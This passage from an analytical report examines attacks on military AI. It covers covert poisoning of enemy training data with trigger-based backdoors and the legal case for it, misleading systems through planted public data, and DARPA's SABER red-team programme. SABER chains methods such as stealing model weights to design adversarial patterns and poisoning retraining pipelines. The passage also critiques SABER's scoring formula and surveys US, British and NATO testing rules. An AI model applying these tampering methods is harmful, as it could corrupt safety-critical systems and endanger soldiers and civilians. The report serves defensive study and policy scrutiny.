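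The model's accuracy was 70% in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines. If an attack halved the number of correct answers in both places, accuracy would fall to 35% and 15%. A defence that blocked the attack completely but left ordinary accuracy unchanged would restore 35 percentage points in Afghanistan but only 15 in the Philippines, where the model would still be wrong 70% of the time. An enemy who could choose to fight in the jungle would lower accuracy from 70% to 30% without altering any images, a larger drop than the attack causes in either place.

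Hardening a model against attack can also lower its accuracy on normal inputs, and adversarially trained models did worse than a standard one in heavy artificial fog. A more direct way to improve performance is to train on better data from the places where the system will operate. Such data can be expensive to label, since one Maven algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. It can also be scarce, as few pictures may exist of a rival's newest missile from the right angle.

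Better image recognition might have made no difference at Minab, because even a flawless model could have read the seven-year-old pictures correctly and still been wrong about what the building had since become. Pfaff (2026) argues in *Fighting with Data* that people, data and models should be judged together, by how well they fit the place where they operate. By that standard, a military could gain more from connecting two databases than from hardening its image recogniser.

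### Data as a military target

In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that as AI analysis of large amounts of data spreads, corrupting that data becomes a possible military strategy. They note that the United States, Russia, China and Israel are all adopting AI decision-support systems, and cite reports that Iran used commercial AI models to find US bases. An enemy gains more by misleading such systems as a military comes to rely on them more.

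An enemy can easily influence some of the data that military AI uses. Maven has taken in the Instagram feeds of Russian soldiers, according to the Kyiv Independent. Russia cannot easily alter a US satellite picture, but it can park real vehicles where a satellite will see them, or tell its soldiers to post misleading photographs. Either tactic may mislead a system without changing its model.

Bresnick and Probasco also warn of serious consequences for civilian uses of data. If a military uses public maps or social media to choose targets, an enemy has a reason to falsify that information, which could also mislead civilians who rely on it.

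US military writers discuss corrupting an adversary's data as well as protecting their own. *From Data to Victory*, an article in a US military journal, urges armed forces to seek "analytic superiority", which includes stopping an adversary from building and using good models. Conti, an army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, makes the legal case for secretly poisoning the training data of enemy military AI in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025).

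Conti argues that data poisoning could qualify as a covert action under US law, even in peacetime. A covert action requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. The law of war would not then be binding, but Conti would still apply three of its principles. Distinction would limit the poisoning to military systems. Proportionality would rule out an operation likely to cause civilian harm excessive relative to its military benefit. Necessity would require a concrete military advantage.

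Proportionality is the hardest of these to satisfy, because a planner has to estimate the harm in advance. A recogniser trained to misread US tanks might also mistake a bus for a tank. Conti proposes triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. But backdoors in language models have sometimes responded to words other than the planted trigger, so a planner could not be sure the effect would stay within those situations.

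Conti also thinks an enemy might keep using a damaged system if it still destroyed things, and then blame the United States for any civilian deaths. That weakens the case for poisoning, since the operation could leave a dangerous weapon in use but less accurate.

### Would corrupting the data work?

The first obstacle to poisoning an enemy's model is access. Conti considers an insider in the enemy's AI programme the surest way to do it, but also the most difficult and dangerous. Publishing false material is far easier, but the attacker does not control whether the enemy collects it, trains on it or filters it out.

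The effects are also uncertain. An attacker usually cannot test the enemy's finished model, and later training may weaken whatever they planted. Conti accepts that poisoning can make errors more likely but cannot guarantee them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list poisoned data, false sensor readings and hidden backdoors as ways to compromise decision-support systems, but base the list on experiments rather than incidents in war. An attack might still help the attacker without causing many errors, because an enemy who stops trusting a system may go back to slower methods.

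The strongest defence is to compare sources. To fake a tank battalion, an enemy might have to produce matching satellite images, radio traffic and social media posts. With 179 feeds, at least one is likely to contradict the others.

Minab shows why cross-checking sources may not be enough. The US military already had information that contradicted its target list, but the two databases were not connected and nobody saw the conflict. Sources can also agree because the same mistake was copied into each of them. And the faster a system produces targets, the less time people have to look for conflicts between sources. Manson told GZERO Media that the ability to cross-check was quietly eroding.

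Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). An automatic check could catch an outdated entry that a tired analyst would miss, but it would add little protection against tampering if it relied on the same corrupted data as the original recommendation.

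### Secrecy and wartime claims

Maven's budget is classified, and the project has been exempt from public requests for information for years. Bateman, who studies AI and used to work at the Pentagon, says he does not know exactly how the US military is using it in Iran. Even the most detailed public history, by Manson, relies heavily on interviews with people involved in the project, and Kraus notes that some of them may have given a selective account.

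The results of investigations can also stay secret. The Pentagon began an inquiry into the Minab strike in March 2026 but had not published the results by October. CNN found that the military had also delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

Claims of success also need checking because they can be misread. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Ukraine said its drones hit 41 aircraft when they attacked Russian air bases in June 2025, while Russia admitted damage to several but disputed the scale. Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes* reports that analysts using satellite pictures confirmed at least 11 destroyed bombers. An aircraft can be hit without being destroyed, but people often repeat the figure of 41 as if it were a count of losses.

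The role of AI in that attack is harder to check than the damage, because a satellite picture of a burnt-out bomber cannot show whether a person or a program chose where to hit it. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reported that Ukraine had used bombers in a museum to train AI to recognise aircraft and strike their weak points. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an independent analysis, describes the weapons as first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by video. These accounts can both be true if software assisted the pilots.

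Repetition can make weak evidence look stronger. Several news stories say that tyres confuse AI, but DroneXL's report and The War Zone's both rely on the same remark by Moore. Accounts of amusing failures, such as the Marines' cardboard box, also spread more easily than accounts of dull tests in which the detector worked.

Successful tampering is probably the event least likely to become public. As with attacks on civilian systems, the victim may not notice the tampering, or may hide it. The attacker also has good reason to keep it secret, because an enemy who found out could retrain the model or stop using it. The lack of confirmed attacks on military AI is therefore only weak evidence that none have happened.

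## How are military AI systems tested against an adversary?

Enemies rarely reveal successful tampering, so armed forces have to look for weaknesses by attacking their own systems. The US military had barely begun to do this in March 2025, when DARPA wrote that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the security risks of battlefield AI therefore "remain largely unknown". This wording appears in SAM Daily (2025), which reposts US government contract notices, and on DARPA's undated programme page, *SABER*. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) repeated the point in February without adding evidence. DARPA does not appear to have revised its assessment since.

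The Marines who evaded a detector by hiding under a cardboard box are only a partial exception, because DARPA was still developing the detector and the Marines improvised their disguises rather than computing an attack. Classified tests may have found more than DARPA can say in public.

The risk is unknown and could be larger or smaller than laboratory results suggest. DARPA's announcement treats those results as an upper bound because an enemy would rarely have the access that researchers assumed. That is reasonable for a single attack, but Bastian also writes that nobody had combined physical, AI, cyber and electronic attacks against one system, and a combination might do damage that no single attack could.

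### Who attacks and who defends

Bastian's slides show the military testing the cybersecurity of ordinary computer systems in six phases, from working out what the system must withstand to a full adversarial assessment in realistic conditions. The slides show only three phases for AI security, the last of which finds isolated weaknesses. The military also had no testing ground, adequate tools or certification guidelines for AI red teams.

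DARPA set up its SABER programme to build a first team of this kind. Three groups take part:

- Blue teams, from existing government research programmes, supply the ground vehicle and the drone.
- Contractors develop ways to attack them, and one contractor combines these into a single toolkit.
- A government team, which can include national laboratories, research centres and military operators, plans the exercises, uses the toolkit and measures the damage.

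The contractors and the government team together form the red team, so the government team scores attacks that it helps carry out. This makes it important to publish the measurements behind each score, or at least to let an independent office check them.

SABER looks for weaknesses but does not fix them. In its answers to prospective contractors, DARPA said that making the blue teams' systems more robust was out of scope, although the red team would share what it learned. Headlines about contractors helping to "defend" military AI can therefore mislead. Defenders could use the findings later, but someone outside SABER would have to fund and test the repairs.

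### Why one attack may need several methods

The red team starts without passwords, model weights or backdoors on the sensors. It has to gain access as an enemy would, which is the main reason it combines methods. For example, the team could break into a computer to steal the model's weights, then use them to design a printed pattern that misleads a vehicle's camera. Stealing the weights would not itself affect the vehicle, but a pattern designed without them might not work.

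DARPA calls such a sequence an AI kill chain. Electronic warfare can be another step in it. If jamming cuts a drone's radio link to its pilot, the drone may have to rely on its own recognition software, which makes an attack on that software more useful. SABER does not study jamming by itself, which is an ordinary electronic attack.

Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model", which is only one of the places an adversary could interfere. The exercises include a working pipeline for retraining the models, so the red team can test poisoning too. A contractor asked whether the blue team would definitely train on any data the red team poisoned. DARPA did not guarantee it, which makes the test more realistic, since a real attacker would have no guarantee either.

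DARPA plans to give the red team white-box, gray-box and black-box access, along with a "hidden-box" level that it does not define. The results will mean little unless DARPA reports them separately for each level.

### A ground vehicle, then a drone

Each nine-month exercise includes four experiments of about a week each, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to set a baseline, and adds the contractors' new tools in the other three.

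In the first exercise, an autonomous vehicle drives across rough ground to a destination while the red team tries to slow it down. The vehicle will probably have cameras, heat sensors, satellite navigation, lidar and radar. A pattern that fools only the cameras may not slow the vehicle, and DARPA has told contractors to consider effects on several sensors.

In a question to DARPA, one contractor described the vehicle as part of RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme, and DARPA's answer did not correct this. DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) describes software that can drive without satellite navigation or a map made in advance, predicts ground it cannot yet see, and becomes more cautious when something looks wrong. If this is the system in the exercise, an attacker might be able to slow it by making it less certain about the ground ahead, without making it see a false object.

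The second exercise uses a helicopter-style drone on reconnaissance and strike missions, and the red team tries to make the missions fail. The drone has fewer sensors, probably only a camera and perhaps a heat sensor, so an attacker has less to fool. But the drone can approach from any direction, while a ground vehicle follows more predictable paths, so a pattern meant to fool the drone has to work from a much wider range of views.

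Bastian argues that these two systems differ enough in viewpoint, lighting, sensors and movement that methods that work on both should apply to new battlefield systems. Two examples are weak evidence for that claim. The exercises also allowed contractors to assume that each vehicle works alone rather than in a swarm. They leave out generative AI, including the language models that now speed up target processing in Maven. Bastian's reason is that industry is already red-teaming generative models but not the older kinds of machine learning built into battlefield systems.

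### A score for the attackers

SABER scores the red team with one number, R, for effectiveness:

R = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a lower P means more damage. T is the time needed to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is its cost, both scaled from 0 to 1. The three weights, θP, θT and θC, add up to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters in that exercise.

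Suppose the ground vehicle normally averages 10 miles per hour and an attack slows it to 6. P is then 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. If T is 0.5, C is 0.4 and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, then

R = 1 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4) = 1 / 0.525 ≈ 1.9

It makes sense to include time and cost in an attack's score, because an attack that takes months to prepare may be ready only after the battle, and an enemy can repeat a cheap one many times. But very different attacks can get the same score, as these three invented cases show.

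| Attack | Speed, in miles per hour | P | T | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack above | 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Slow, costly and damaging | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Quick, cheap and useless | 10 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.9 |

The last attack has no effect on the vehicle. A commander would want to know which of the three attacks an enemy could carry out, but R does not show this.

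DARPA expects R to rise by 10% over the baseline in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth. With a baseline of 1.9, the final target would be about 2.7. The red team could reach it without slowing the vehicle any further, by cutting both T and C to 0.15. That would be progress, because the same damage would take far less effort, but it would not mean that the team had found a more serious weakness.

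A rising score would also be hard to interpret. Bastian hypothesises that a red team with the new tools can assess a system better than a team without them, but in the published plan one red team returns to the same system four times. The team could improve because of the tools or because it has got to know the vehicle. A second team with equal practice but only the old tools would separate the two explanations, and the plan does not mention one.

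Average speed can also be a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is. If an attack hides a ditch from the vehicle's sensors, the vehicle may maintain its speed until it drives in. An attack that makes the vehicle stop in front of harmless grass would probably score as more effective because it lowers the average speed more, even though the hidden ditch could destroy the vehicle.

The published definitions of P conflict for the drone. DARPA's announcement divides performance under attack by normal performance. If the drone normally completes 90% of its missions and an attack cuts that to 40%, P is 0.44. A stronger attack that cuts it to 10% gives a P of 0.11, and R correctly rises. Read literally, Bastian's slides instead divide the failure rate under attack by the normal success rate. The two attacks would then have a P of 0.67 and 1.0, and the stronger one would get a lower R. The slides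 are probably just loosely worded, but readers of a drone score need to know which definition the testers used.

The slides also suggest using 1/R as a proxy for operational security risk, but this appears to be backwards. R rises when the red team finds a quicker, cheaper or more damaging attack, so 1/R falls as attacks improve. 1/R makes more sense as a measure of how well the system resists attack.

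Scores from the two exercises won't be comparable either, because DARPA will decide how to scale time and cost after each baseline experiment and may change the weights for the drone. The announcement says the measure is meant to reveal a range of trade-offs instead of a single best attack. Publishing P, T and C separately would do this and remove most of the problems above.

### No public results yet

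DARPA planned to start in early November 2025 but began about three months later. At least three SABER contracts are now in force:

- One is worth up to $4.7 million and runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028, according to HigherGov (2026), a site that tracks government contracts.
- BAE Systems has one worth up to $3.9 million with the same dates. HigherGov records 51 bids in the competition.
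- Kitware, a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. Kitware (2026) says that it leads the development of physical attacks and will take part in field tests.

Together these come to about $12.6 million. Other contracts may exist that DARPA has not announced.

If the 24 months began on 1 February 2026, the ground exercise should have started in June 2026 and should end in February 2027. Three of its four experiments would have finished by the end of November 2026. The drone exercise would run from March to November 2027. These dates come from the original timetable, and DARPA has not said publicly whether it is keeping to them.

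DARPA has published no results from either exercise. It may never publish many, because attending the experiments requires a Secret clearance and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish anything. Detailed findings could help an enemy, so some secrecy is justified. DARPA could still report how the damage varied with the attacker's access without identifying the weakness or the system.

So far, the contracts show that DARPA is paying people to find out how serious the risks are, but they are not evidence that the risks are high. The agency also does not treat the underlying science as settled. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced a research plan drawn up with the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and NSF lists resistance to "a thinking adversary" among the challenges.

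### US rules for military testing

US policy already requires operational tests of military AI, meaning tests of a finished system in conditions close to those of real use. The Department of Defense issued two manuals on such testing on the same day in December 2024. *DoDM 5000.101* (2024) assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It applies to systems that the department acquires, so it covers the whole vehicle or weapon, not just the model. *DoDM 5000.99* (2024) sets procedures for realistic tests of whether a system can survive attack.

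DARPA made its assessment three months after these manuals appeared. Bastian's missing phases suggest that rules required AI security tests before anyone knew how to carry them out well. SABER's intended users include the Pentagon's operational test office, which issued both manuals. If the programme succeeds, its methods could fill part of the gap.

Developers also test a system while they are building it, when faults are cheaper to fix. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers this stage for complete autonomous systems and comes closer to SABER's aim. Its methods include adversarial testing, continuous testing and runtime assurance, which means checks that keep a system within safe limits while it operates. The guidebook is advisory, so a programme manager who is short of time can set it aside more freely than a direct order.

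Retesting after updates may be the hardest part to do in practice. DARPA says RACER's developers can retrain a model in a day, where earlier systems needed weeks. A single SABER experiment takes about a week, plus months of preparation. If a unit retrained its vehicles every few days, a red team could not attack each version before soldiers used it. Testers would have to decide which updates need a full attack and which need only an automatic comparison with the previous version.

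### The 2026 defence act

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, has two main sections on AI security. Section 1512 requires the Department of Defense to set a department-wide policy on the security of AI and machine learning. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* reports that the policy was due within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. It must cover a system's whole life and include protection against threats specific to AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* says the department also had to review how well its policies work and report by 31 August.

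For systems that the Pentagon buys, Section 1513 requires a framework of physical and cyber security standards against risks including insider threats, data poisoning and adversarial tampering, according to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025). The framework must include continuous monitoring and incident reporting procedures. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) notes that the Pentagon must weigh the costs of security requirements against their benefits, so a logistics assistant and an armed drone need not meet the same requirements.

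Apollo Research also lists standards for testing, auditing and monitoring among the act's requirements. Their effect depends on what the Pentagon writes into them. Testing could mean a red team with months to adapt, or a fixed list of known attacks. The twelve language-model defences described earlier did well against fixed attacks but badly against people who adapted. Continuous monitoring cannot replace testing, because it can only catch attacks that somebody actually makes.

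The act also requires a framework for assessing the AI models that the department uses, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold. Lawfare warns that the Pentagon's emphasis on speed may make this framework less focused on safety than the law's wording suggests, but sees more agreement between the Pentagon and Congress on AI cybersecurity. Sections 1512 and 1513 are therefore more likely than this framework to lead to serious testing.

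### Guidance from the NSA, Britain and NATO

In April 2024, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, including those of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, advice for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. It recommends adversarial testing after a model has changed, a full evaluation before a new version is used, and audits by outside experts. It is more specific about retesting than the summaries of the defence act. It covers a model's stored weights and the computers and connections around it in detail, but it focuses mainly on cybersecurity, so it offers less help against attacks such as a printed pattern placed in front of a drone's camera.

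Britain's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) recommends that developers should test the security of their systems before release and treat a major update as a new version that needs new tests. The code is voluntary and aimed at AI in general, so it does not set the conditions for a military field trial.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits its members to testing the safety, security and robustness of military AI throughout a system's life. The commitment covers specific uses of AI, which is better than approving a model in isolation, and it refers to national and NATO certification. But it is only a principle, and does not specify who should attack a system, how much the attackers should know about it or how long they should have. A red team's result depends heavily on those three choices, so two allies could follow the principle and still run tests of very different strength.
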